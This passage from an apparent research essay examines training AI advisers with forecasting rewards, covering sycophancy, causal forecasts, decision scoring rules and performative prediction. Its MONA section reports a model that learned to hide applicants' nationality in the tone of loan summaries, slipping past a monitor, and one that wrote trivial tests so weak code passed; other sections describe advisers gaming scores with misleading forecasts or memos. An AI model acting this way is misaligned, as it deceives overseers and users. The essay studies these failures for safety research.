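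No published experiment appears to vary the order of approval and outcome rewards, but *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) shows that a later training stage can greatly change how much a model resists the user's opinion. On a sycophancy test, SmolLM3 wrongly gave way to the user in 24.5% of its responses before the stage that trained it to imitate example answers, and in 53.4% after it. Preference training raised Tülu 3's score by 7.2 points on a different test, which measured agreement with users' opinions. Developers who add outcome training should therefore measure sycophancy again after all training is finished, even if the later stages don't use approval rewards.

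### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured sycophancy in the same model before and after forecasting training. Researchers could run one with existing methods and resolved forecasting questions. Because they would know the outcomes, they could simulate users with any level of accuracy. A user with 60% accuracy would predict the actual outcome on 60% of the questions and the opposite on the rest.

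They would need at least four versions of one model:

- the original, without further training;
- one trained on neutral forecasting questions;
- one trained on the same questions with users' opinions and records added;
- one trained on the questions with opinions, but with rewards assigned at random.

The last version would reveal any change caused by reading the material rather than by the reward. All four would then answer new questions, first without the user's opinion and then with it. The researchers would vary the user's prediction, the user's record, and whether the user is a minister or an intern. They would also attribute the same opinions to a third party. For a question that starts at 30%, the correct forecasts would be as follows, whatever the user's rank.

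| User's record | User predicts talks | User predicts no talks |
|---|---|---|
| Right 50% of the time | 30% | 30% |
| Right 60% of the time | 39% | 22% |
| Right 90% of the time | 79% | 5% |

Any movement towards the opinion of a user with a 50% record would be sycophantic. If training on neutral questions reduced this movement, accuracy training would carry over to users' opinions without data that includes them. If only the version trained with opinions improved, developers would have to include opinions in training. A model that moved further for a minister than for an intern with the same record would be deferring to rank, and one that stayed near 30% for a user with a 90% record would have learned to give users' opinions too little weight. These shifts are easier to measure than differences in forecasting skill, because comparing two answers to the same question removes the luck of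 the outcome.

To test open-ended advice, the researchers could ask the model for a memo that assumes the user is right, then use Botas and colleagues' method to estimate the probability the memo conveys. They could then add approval training before, during or after the outcome training and repeat all the tests. Some prompts should give only the minister's title, since real users seldom have a verified track record. The correct forecast for those prompts would depend on how often such ministers had been right about similar events, so the researchers would have to build that frequency into the training data.

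## Why an accurate forecast is not yet good advice

Suppose that training has worked, and an adviser model gives the minister a well-calibrated 30% chance of talks, whatever the minister hopes to hear. The minister still has to decide whether to impose sanctions, which involves three different questions:

1. What will happen? A forecast of talks within six months covers every way they could come about, including the possibility that the minister never imposes sanctions.
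2. What would happen under each option? If talks have a 30% chance with sanctions and a 28% chance without them, the sanctions achieve almost nothing.
3. Which option should the minister choose? The answer also depends on what sanctions cost and how much the minister values talks.

An outcome reward can score a forecast but not a full comparison of the options, because the minister takes only one and nobody sees what the others would have led to.

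### A threat that does nothing

In an invented example, half of all crises between states are mild and half are severe. Leaders threaten force only in the mild ones because they fear that a threat in a severe crisis would start a war, but threats actually have no effect on the outcome.

| | Mild crisis | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Do leaders threaten force? | always | never |
| Chance of a peaceful end with a threat | 80% | 30% |
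| Chance of a peaceful end without a threat | 80% | 30% |

A model given data on threats but not on severity will learn to forecast peace at 80% after a threat and 30% otherwise. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Their average Brier score is 0.185, against 0.248 for a model that always forecasts 55%, so training rewards the model for using threats. They improve its forecasts because a threat reveals that the leader considers the crisis mild. But if a leader in a severe crisis asks what a threat would achieve, the model's answer of 80% is 50 points too high.

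The model has learned to make a conditional forecast of how often peace follows when leaders choose to threaten, but the leader needs a causal forecast of what would happen if this leader made a threat in this crisis. The records can't even rule out that threats are harmful. If a threat cut the chance of peace in a severe crisis from 30% to 10%, the records would be the same, because no leader has made a threat in a severe crisis.

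Telling the model how severe each crisis is would solve the problem in this example. But real leaders also act on secret reports and private impressions, so a model seldom sees everything that influenced their decisions. Outcome training would eventually correct the error once leaders followed the advice, because a forecast of 80% gets a poor average Brier score of 0.46 in severe crises. However, that correction would require outcomes from real crises, possibly including wars.

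If leaders instead decided by coin toss whether to make a threat, peace would follow 55% of the time with or without one, and the model would learn that threats don't affect whether peace follows. Researchers who study how to pay experts for advice have arrived at a similar remedy.

### Scoring the options nobody tried

A ministry could ask the adviser to forecast the outcome of each option, choose an option, and score only that option's forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a market of this kind in 1999, in which traders forecast the results of every possible action and the organiser cancels bets on actions not taken.

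*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how a market whose forecasts guide a decision can reward a lie. A company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the better forecast. The market puts the chance of a profit at 67% for solar and 40% for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 33%. If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the expert reports 33% for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

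A single adviser can gain in an even simpler way. Suppose offering trade has a 50% chance of bringing the rival to talks, and doing nothing has a 2% chance.

| Adviser's forecasts | Minister's choice | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 50%, doing nothing 2% | make the offer | 0.25 |
| Offer 1%, doing nothing 2% | do nothing | 0.02 |

Nobody scores the false 1%, because the minister never makes the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* describes a general version of the problem. A Brier score on the recommended option can favour an option whose result is certain to be bad over the best option, if the best option's result is uncertain. If answers that play down uncertain options tend to score better, training will make them more common, even if the adviser model never plans to deceive anyone.

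Othman and Sandholm first formalised the problem in 2010, for decision makers who always take the option that looks best. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, constructed a repair. The decision maker chooses each option with some known probability d, and divides the score by it:

score = (1/d) × s(forecast for the chosen option, outcome)

Here s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. If the minister takes an option 5% of the time, the score for that option's forecast is multiplied by 20 whenever it is taken, so every option's forecast has an average weight of 1. The adviser can still influence the choice, but doing so doesn't improve its expected score. In the trade example, the honest pair of forecasts now has an expected penalty of 0.27 (0.25 for the offer plus 0.02 for doing nothing), while the false pair has 0.51.

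Chen, Kash and colleagues also proved that a scoring rule can strictly reward honest forecasts for every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If an unattractive option had a one in a thousand chance, each case in which it was chosen would count a thousand times, which could mean enormous payments in a market and means very noisy rewards in training. Learning about rarely chosen options is also slow. By the earlier rule of thumb, it takes about 21 outcomes to tell a correct forecast of 30% from one of 70%. If the minister chose sanctions only 5% of the time, the ministry would need about 420 decisions to see 21 outcomes of sanctions.

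Political leaders can hardly accept such a lottery. Its result has to be binding, so a minister who has just read that the trade offer is much more promising must sometimes do nothing anyway. The lottery also has to include every option on which the minister wants honest advice, even those that may be disastrous. No minister could defend a military strike to parliament by saying it was chosen at random. If the minister overrules the draw whenever the result looks dangerous, the dangerous options have no chance of being chosen, and forecasts about them are no longer guaranteed to be honest.

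*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reduces what the decision maker has to risk by making two or more forecasters compete, so that one gains exactly what the others lose. The lottery then needs to cover only some of the options to reward honest forecasts about those options. This might be acceptable for choosing which regions try a new inspection scheme first, but a choice between two versions of a sanctions package would still be hard to leave to chance.

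### Rewarding the result of a recommendation

A minister who rejects the lottery can ask for only a recommendation and reward the adviser according to how well things turn out. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to giving an expert shares in the client's project. For example, if the minister values talks at +1 and failed sanctions at −1, the adviser receives a fixed fraction of whichever value results. The adviser then does best by recommending the option with the highest expected value to the minister, who can always follow the advice.

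Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scoring rule that keeps the recommendation honest can strictly reward accuracy about only one feature of the recommended option's results, their expected value. Suppose one policy is certain to achieve a partial success worth 0.5, while another has an even chance of a full success worth 1 or a failure worth 0. A minister facing an election would want to know which kind of policy the adviser is recommending. But both have an expected value of 0.5, so no such rule gives the adviser a positive reason to report the difference.

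The rule also matters when a ministry consults several advisers. None of them should earn points when the policy fails, because a model that did could raise its score by steering the minister towards a bad policy.

Using such results to train a language model raises two further difficulties. First, someone has to put a value on the outcome, and if the minister does it, the reward becomes another late rating with the same outcome bias. Second, GRPO has to compare several answers to the same question. One outcome is enough to score 16 different forecasts, but the minister can try only one of 16 recommended policies. Comparing recommendations across different crises would bring back the problem of the useless threat, because a model that recommended threats only in mild crises, which usually end well, would earn high rewards.

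These difficulties disappear when the decision doesn't affect the event. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a way to score a recommendation against an external outcome, whether or not anyone followed the recommendation. A foreign ministry could score advice on evacuating an embassy before a possible coup this way, since the evacuation is unlikely to cause or prevent the coup. If evacuating counts as a loss of 1 and staying through a coup as a loss of 20, a program can score both recommendations as soon as it is clear whether the coup took place. It can't score advice on sanctions this way, because sanctions are meant to change what the rival does.

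### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also directly influence the event it predicts. A minister who hears that talks are likely may send envoys and prepare an agenda, which makes talks more likely. The standard theory of proper scoring rules assumes that forecasts have no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to McCarthy, who supposed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event.

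*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that a forecast does not affect the outcome. If f(p) is the chance of the event after the adviser announces the forecast p, an honest forecast is a fixed point, where f(p) = p, so it is still correct after people react to it. The paper shows that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point.

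In the sanctions case, suppose that

f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p

Each ten-point increase in the forecast then makes talks two points more likely. The honest forecast is 30%, because 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3. Its expected Brier score is 0.210. A forecast of 23% lowers the chance of talks to 29% and scores slightly better, at 0.207. The adviser improves its score by making talks less likely, because unlikely events are easier to predict. If the forecast had twice the influence, with f(p) = 0.18 + 0.4p, the best-scoring forecast would be 0%, even though talks would still have an 18% chance.

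Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect one. Under the formula in the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct once published. But a forecast of 100% has the best expected Brier score, so an AI that optimised its score would publish that forecast and cause a run about 95% of the time.

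To estimate how large such errors might be, the researchers generated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10, and errors of more than 5–10% were common. The cases were toy models with randomly drawn effects, so they don't show how strongly a real minister would react to a forecast.

Better scoring rules offer only a partial solution. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that some rules can make the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. But the stakes then differ enormously between probabilities, so a model trained with such a rule might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every case within a given limit on influence. In *Scoring Rules for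 Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, but only within a particular model of yes-or-no questions.

Changing the training is more promising. Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods that treat the event's probability as fixed while adjusting the forecast to match it. If the adviser in the first sanctions example starts with a forecast of 50%, the chance of talks is 34%. Training moves the forecast to 34%, which lowers the chance to 30.8%, and after a few more rounds the forecast and the chance both settle at 30%.

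Training on past events avoids the incentive in a similar way, because a forecast made today can't change what happened last year. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting experiments therefore gave their models no direct reward for influencing events. The incentive would arise if a ministry trained its adviser on forecasts that ministers had read and acted on. Developers could weaken it by showing ministers one forecast and training the model on others, sampled separately for the same question.

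Even without the incentive, a correct forecast can do harm. In the bank example, repeated retraining leads to a forecast of 10% if the AI's first forecast is below 60%, and 90% if it is above. Both final forecasts are honest and well calibrated, but the bank will probably survive in one case and fail in the other. The developers can't use an accuracy score to decide which forecast they should want.

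### Judging advice before the outcome

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that training on observed outcomes could become dangerous as AI systems grow more capable. They worry about multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action makes a later one score well. For instance, an adviser model might persuade the ministry in January to count any contact between officials as "talks". In June it would earn an excellent score for having predicted talks, and the ministry might never notice the connection.

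Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rewards each step separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the rewards that follow it. MONA credits the action with

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The January advice would be rewarded only if reviewers thought the definition of talks was good, and the June score would add nothing to the reward.

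The researchers, at Google DeepMind, tested this on a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash that assessed invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe applicants of the wrong nationality more negatively and then based its decision on the tone. For a Welsh woman whose expenses almost equalled her income, the summary presented this as a sign of low debt, but for an otherwise identical English woman, it described her disposable income as extremely low. A monitor that looked for references to nationality caught almost nothing. The model trained with MONA did about as well as it could without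 using nationality, and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

In a second experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs passed. With MONA, the model received a lower reward during training but wrote better programs, as measured by a separate set of tests.

Farquhar and colleagues contrast their approach with the hindsight ratings of Liang and colleagues, which aim to prevent sycophancy by showing the rater simulated consequences. To show the danger of basing approval on results, they had a fixed copy of the model make the decision in the loan task and used the copy's score as the approval. The model being trained again learned to convey nationality through its summaries. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what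 happens afterwards.

MONA has a drawback for a minister's adviser. A flattering forecast earns immediate approval in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA can't prevent this kind of sycophancy. It also keeps a model from learning good strategies that its overseers don't understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, and their evidence comes from small, artificial tasks. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, and in the programming task the researchers told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer, so that training had room to improve its performance.

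Developers could try to combine the two approaches by training a forecaster on resolved events and using it as the overseer. It would predict the results of each recommendation, and developers would reward the adviser based on this prediction instead of waiting for the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues consider a similar arrangement with a prediction market and warn that traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so reward the trick. Similarly, a forecaster predicting whether the ministry will record "talks" would give the loose definition a high score. The forecaster would also need to predict what each policy would cause, but training on past events might teach it only that threats and peace tend to occur together.

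### The wish to look right

A ministry will also judge its adviser informally by whether the adviser's predictions came true. This can distort the advice even when the adviser cannot influence events and has no stake in the policy.

Suppose an adviser can answer only "talks" or "no talks", and talks have a 30% chance before anyone investigates. A good adviser's evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, and a poor adviser's only 50% of the time. The minister and the adviser both initially think the adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. If the minister takes the answers at face value, a correct answer raises the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to 62%, and a wrong one lowers it to 29%.

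The adviser now finds evidence that talks are coming, which justifies raising the estimate from 30% to 44%. "No talks" is still more likely to prove right, so it is the better answer for the adviser's reputation. If the evidence points the other way, the estimate falls to 19%. The adviser answers "no talks" in both cases, and the minister never hears about the evidence.

Asking the adviser for a probability and grading it with the Brier score solves this problem, because the adviser then does best by reporting 44% in one case and 19% in the other. The problem returns if officials count only how often a forecast was on the right side of 50%, or remember only a few striking successes. If a company used such a count to decide which version of its model to sell, it would select for the same distortion, even if it had trained every version with a proper scoring rule.

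An adviser may also gain from one decision over another. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes compensating such experts when a decision goes against their interest, so that they no longer care which option the client takes. If a model's reward included 0.1 points whenever the minister adopted a particular policy, developers could add the same 0.1 when the minister rejected it. But they would first have to know that the bonus existed and how large it was, which is difficult if it comes from a learned approval reward.

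### An honest number in an encouraging memo

A forecasting reward scores only the final probability, so an adviser model could earn the same score with either of these memos to the minister:

- The chance of talks is 30%. The rival's reserves are falling and its currency is at a ten-year low, so the government has a rare opportunity to act.
- The chance of talks is 30%. The sanctions will probably fail, because an ally is buying the exports that they would block.

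If the reward also includes user approval, training will favour the memo that users approve of more. The loan experiment showed that a model can convey a lot through tone alone.

The explanation that comes with a forecast matters because, as *Telling the Future* argues, a single probability is hard to act on. Decision makers also need to know why an event is likely and what would make it more or less so. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether rewarding correct answers also improves the reasoning behind them. They trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers, and measured two properties of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

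The first measure shows whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off at different points, made the model answer, and compared the probability of its final answer at each point with the probability after the full text. If cutting the text makes no difference, the answer was effectively fixed before the explanation began. The second measure shows whether the reasoning is enough for another model to reach the answer. The researchers deleted the answer from the text and gave the rest to a second model, once with the original question and once without it. If the second model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

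Training made the main model, Qwen2.5-3B, more accurate, but its answers depended less on its reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the reasoning became less sufficient in 17. Dependence and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well, which suggests the written reasoning contributed little.

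Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight tasks where the model reasoned poorly, they first trained it to imitate a stronger model's explanations. Without this step, fewer than 10% of explanations were sufficient by the end of training, compared with about 65% after imitating 64 examples and about 75% after 512. The second remedy, adding either measure to the reward, also improved the reasoning without reducing accuracy. The results show that developers can't assume a more accurate answer comes with a better explanation. But the tasks were puzzles with definite answers, so we can't tell from them how forecasting rewards affect political memos.

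Developers could adapt the test of sufficiency to the minister's memo. They would delete the stated probability, ask a separate model to estimate the chance of talks from the remaining text, and apply the Brier score to this estimate too. If the model estimates 60% from the encouraging memo, the memo's expected score is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.21 for a memo that leads the model to estimate 30%. The reward would then penalise misleading emphasis as well as a misleading number.

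A model could learn to satisfy the reader with one sober sentence and fill the rest of the memo with encouragement. Real officials may skim that sentence and remember the encouragement, so developers would have to compare the reader's estimates with the officials' own.

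## Why scored questions are mostly quick, countable and common

A model can be trained with an outcome reward only on questions that have a clear rule for settling them, an answer that the public can look up, and a date that passes before training starts. The minister's question about talks within six months can meet these conditions, but many questions that leaders ask can't, such as whether an alliance will hold or whether a pension reform will keep its legitimacy.

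### How questions get into a training set

Requiring a clear answer eliminates most candidate questions. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write about 745,000 questions from news articles. A second model rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. The researchers then kept one question per article, removed leaked answers and excluded questions with numerical answers, which left 52,183 questions, or 7% of the original set. Each answer had to be unique and short, usually one to three words. Nearly 45% of the answers are people's names and another 20% are places. This format allows a question about who will become prime minister but not one about whether voters will accept the new prime minister's reforms.

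Prediction markets offer the questions that their users want to bet on. Chandak and colleagues note that the main platforms all have too much American politics, and that each has its own speciality: cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket, technology on Metaculus, sport on Kalshi and users' personal lives on Manifold. Developers then filter the questions further. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected Polymarket events that stayed open for more than seven days, traded steadily and had enough news coverage, and dropped those whose price stayed nearly flat. A market on whether a stable alliance will survive the year could be dropped because nothing happens for months.

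A fixed time window also excludes slow questions. Training events in *Forecast-Dojo* had to open and close within the same nine months. If questions open at a steady rate, 89% of the one-month questions that open in such a window also close in it, but only 33% of six-month questions and no one-year questions do.

A longer window helps only up to a point. Forecast dates should fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, and the answers must be known before training starts, so no question can take longer to resolve than the time between the two. In *AlphaBet*, Ye and colleagues trained a model released in July 2025 on events up to February 2026, which limits the questions to about seven months. To train on questions that take five years to resolve, developers would have to wait and then train a five-year-old model, or replay older cases with a model that has read only older text.

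Developers who ask about events that haven't happened yet have even more reason to prefer questions that resolve quickly. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes questions written from about 800 web sources, each with an answer due three to seven days later. The table compares this training set with others.

| Training set | Source of questions | Number | Time to the answer | Topics |
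|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* | Polymarket and a language model | 680 | 3 to 7 days for the model's questions | Finance, politics, sport, technology, entertainment |
| Ye and colleagues, *AlphaBet* | Polymarket | 1,028 events | Median of 8 days | Polymarket's mix |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | News articles | 5,120 | Days to several weeks | Politics, economics, corporate actions and others |
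| Afifi and colleagues | Polymarket | 2,113 | 7 to 90 days | 40% politics, 34% cryptocurrency and finance |
| Chandak and colleagues | News articles | 52,183 | At least a month after the latest news supplied | Sport, geopolitics, crime, entertainment and others |
| Mantic, in the Thinking Machines post | A language model | About 10,000 | Not stated | Not stated |

Even when a large share of the questions are political, they may not be the kind that leaders ask. For example, the Polymarket question about how often Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at a press event counts as political.

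### What a leader wants to know

Suppose a president asks whether an alliance will hold for the next ten years, meaning whether the ally would fight. Only an attack would reveal that, so nobody will find out if the alliance deters every attack. A question writer could instead check whether the treaty is still in force.

The pension reform has no agreed rule either. Polls measure whether people like it, and tax records show whether they comply, but people can resent a reform and still accept it as legitimate. Twenty years later, with the government that asked the question long out of office, two fair-minded observers could still disagree about whether the reform had kept its legitimacy.

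### Rewarding one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend more time on the skills the tests measure and less on curiosity or creative thinking.

A small model shows when this does damage. Suppose an analyst spends q hours a day on quick questions, which the ministry can score, and s hours on slow ones, which it can't. The analyst chooses the hours that maximise

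3(q + s) + bq − ½(q² + s²) − kqs

The first term is the satisfaction of doing either kind of work, and b is a bonus for each hour of effective work on quick questions. The remaining terms are the burden of effort. The number k determines whether work on one task makes the other more tiring (positive k) or, through practice, easier (negative k). The table shows the hours the analyst chooses without a bonus and with a bonus of 1.5.

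| Relation between the tasks | Quick and slow hours without a bonus | Quick and slow hours with a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 2 and 2 | 4 and 1 |
| They are independent (k = 0) | 3 and 3 | 4.5 and 3 |
| They support each other (k = −0.5) | 6 and 6 | 8 and 7 |

The bonus harms slow work only when the tasks compete. Even then, the ministry may gain if it values both kinds of work equally, because total hours rise from 4 to 5. But if an hour of slow work is worth three times an hour of quick work, the total value falls from 8 to 7. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that in such cases an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

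A language model doesn't tire, but training on quick questions changes the same internal numbers that it uses to answer slow ones. This could make it better or worse at slow questions, or have no effect. Developers could follow Holmström and Milgrom's advice by training a separate forecaster and letting the adviser model consult it. The adviser would then benefit from outcome training without being changed by it, though it would still have to judge when a forecast answers the minister's question.

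### Neglect and harm in language models

The most direct evidence comes from a comparison of two kinds of scorable question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 yes-or-no questions, 20,000 open questions, or 10,000 of each, then tested it on open questions. They used a Brier-based score, where higher is better and a forecast with no confidence scores 0. The original model scored −0.009. Training on yes-or-no questions raised the score to only 0.004, compared with 0.065 for the mixture and 0.086 for open questions alone.

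This looks like neglect, because the untrained skill barely changed. Chandak and colleagues describe the result as a minimal gain in one place and as harm in another, but the scores support the milder description. The yes-or-no questions came from the past five years of the platform Manifold, so the model may have remembered some outcomes, which would have made those questions poor practice. The experiment can't show what happens to questions that nobody can score, which matter most here.

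Training might do harm by teaching a model to replace a broad question with a narrow one. Forecasters have to read a question's resolution rule closely, and Ye and colleagues instruct their model to do this first, warning that a forecast of the wrong quantity scores zero however good the reasoning. This is sound advice when there is a rule, but a minister's question seldom has one, and a model trained to look for a rule might invent one.

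For instance, a minister asks whether an alliance will hold, and the model answers 98% because it expects the treaty to remain in force for another year. That forecast may be perfectly calibrated, but if there is only a 60% chance that the ally would send troops, the minister has learned almost nothing about the risk that it won't, and may feel reassured.

A related risk is that the model stops declining to give a number. Afifi and colleagues gave their model a reward of 0.55 for submitting no forecast, but a forecast of 50% always earned 0.75, so declining was never the best choice. This rule makes sense for market questions, where some probability is always useful. But when the question is whether a reform is legitimate, a precise figure could hide the fact that there is no agreed meaning of "legitimate".

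Both harms are conjecture. Researchers could test for them by asking a model broad political questions before and after forecasting training. People who don't know which version wrote each answer would then judge whether it addresses the original question, openly addresses a narrower one, or addresses a narrower one without saying so. Openly narrowing the question can be good advice, because it lets the minister object.

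### One per cent or three per cent

Leaders often need advice about events that are unlikely but disastrous. Suppose one adviser gives a crisis a 1% chance of ending in war and another gives it 3%. A precaution that costs 20 units would prevent a loss of 1,000. The precaution is worth taking if the chance is 3%, because the expected loss is 30, but not if the chance is 1%, because the expected loss is only 10.

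Outcomes can eventually show which adviser is right, but slowly. Each crisis that ends peacefully favours the 1% adviser by a factor of 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. Each war favours the 3% adviser by a factor of 3. If 1% is the true chance, the average evidence from one case, measured in natural logarithms, is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.03) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.97) ≈ 0.0092

Reaching evidence of 20 to 1 (ln 20, or about 3.0) takes about 325 independent cases on average. By the same measure, telling the minister's 30% forecast from the flattering 70% takes only about nine.

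Even 325 cases may mislead, because the number of wars among them varies around an average of about three. There is about a 59% chance of three wars or fewer, in which case the evidence favours the 1% adviser by at least 26 to 1. But there is also about an 11% chance of six or more, which would favour the wrong adviser.

Few past crises are comparable. The International Crisis Behavior project, an academic database, lists nearly 500 international crises in the century after 1918, or about five a year. At that rate, collecting 325 new ones would take 65 years, and most would be too different from the minister's crisis to count. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) identified only 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, none of which ended in nuclear war. If the two advisers had disagreed about the risk of nuclear war, those 20 cases would favour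 the lower estimate by just 1.5 to 1. Many of them also involved the same rivals, so they weren't independent.

Filters in training sets also remove many rare events in other fields, such as bank failures or resignations, from which a model could learn that it tends to exaggerate small risks. Afifi and colleagues kept only questions with a market probability between 10% and 90%, so their model could never practise on events that traders priced at 1% or 3%.

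The filter that Ye, Wang and colleagues describe in *Forecast-Dojo* has a subtler problem, because it removes events only when the market was already nearly certain of the outcome that occurred. Suppose they applied this rule literally, with a 95% threshold, to 100 events that each had a 3% chance of happening and were priced at 3%. About 97 wouldn't happen, and the filter would remove them. The other three would have happened, so a model trained on them would learn to greatly overestimate the chance of unlikely events. A filter based only on the price, like the one Afifi and colleagues used, avoids this bias.

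Some forecasting systems can't express such differences. One system that Ye and colleagues adapted for comparison limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 5% and 95%, so both advisers would have to say 5%.

### How far ahead people can see

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political forecasts from experts over two decades and reported that their accuracy declined towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

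Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) gave experts a better opportunity in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, which studied two things that seldom change, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chance of changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster over longer periods for border changes than for the spread of nuclear weapons.

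So political knowledge can remain useful for decades on some subjects. But the study is an easy test, because anyone who predicts that borders won't change will usually be right, while a leader mostly needs to know when they will.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to connect short and long horizons by asking superforecasters and subject experts about risks to humanity up to 2100, along with questions that would resolve within a few years. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the early questions and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, although both underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave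 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

The institute had hoped that the early scores would help it judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but accuracy on the early questions had no clear relationship with people's estimates of extinction risk. A ministry therefore can't settle a dispute about the distant future by asking which adviser did better last year. Short-range skill could still be useful over longer periods, because nobody knows which of the long-range estimates are right.

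### Whether skill on quick questions carries over

The best reply to these worries is that forecasting skill may be general. A model that learns to start from how often similar events occur, to distrust dramatic stories and to avoid overconfidence should also do better on slow questions. The gains in *Future-as-Label* carried over from machine-written questions to human-written ones from Metaculus, but Turtel and colleagues suggest that the Metaculus questions may have been easier to research because they often concern prominent events with wide news coverage. A secret negotiation or the slow decay of an institution would get less coverage.

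The benefit may also differ by subject. Chandak and colleagues found that training raised accuracy on questions from the Guardian newspaper by 11.6 percentage points for world news and 3.2 for American news, but left it unchanged for general sport and slightly lowered it for football. There were only 20 questions on world news and 37 on sport, so the difference could be luck.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that sport is hard to forecast because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches uncertain. In one study of sport, prediction markets improved on a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 Brier points. Professional forecasters on Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, improved on it by about 0.13. A model might therefore learn more per question from a training set with more politics and less sport, even if every answer still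 arrives within weeks.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that some slow questions may be more predictable than quick ones. Someone who fully understood both AI and economics might be able to say whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, but nobody could know enough to predict the winner of an evenly matched game. If that is right, forecasts on slow questions are limited by lack of knowledge, and better models could improve them. But those models would need to know how economies and institutions change over decades, and predicting next week's news gives them little practice at that.

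Questions that resolve within days are a poor test of how well a model judges long-term risks. Suppose an alliance has a 20% chance of breaking up within ten years, spread evenly over time. Its chance of breaking up within eight days, the median horizon in *AlphaBet*, is about 0.05%. If the ten-year risk were 40%, the eight-day chance would be about 0.11%. A model could answer "almost certainly not" in both cases and lose hardly any points.

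Telling a 20% risk that an alliance will fail within ten years from a 40% risk, with expected evidence of 20 to 1, would take about 33 ten-year questions, each on a different alliance, or about 13,300 eight-day questions. The short questions would cover some 290 years of alliance history, and the long ones up to 330. Cutting a decade into short questions therefore gives hundreds of times as many questions but almost no extra evidence about slow risks. Training on quick questions can improve a model's judgement about alliances only by teaching it something that also applies to them, such as what a failing partnership looks like.

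### Changing the mix of questions

Developers can give important questions more weight in the reward. Suppose 100 of 5,000 training questions concern wars and alliances, and developers want these to make up half of the total weight. Each must then count 25 times, and every other question about half. This makes the training signal noisier. A standard formula for the effective number of questions is

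(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it gives about 392, so a set of 5,000 questions would be roughly as noisy as 392 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't help with kinds of question missing from the set.

The weights also have to depend on the question and not on how it turned out. A developer who worries about missed wars might be tempted to multiply the penalty by ten whenever a war occurs. For a true chance of 1%, the best-scoring forecast would then be

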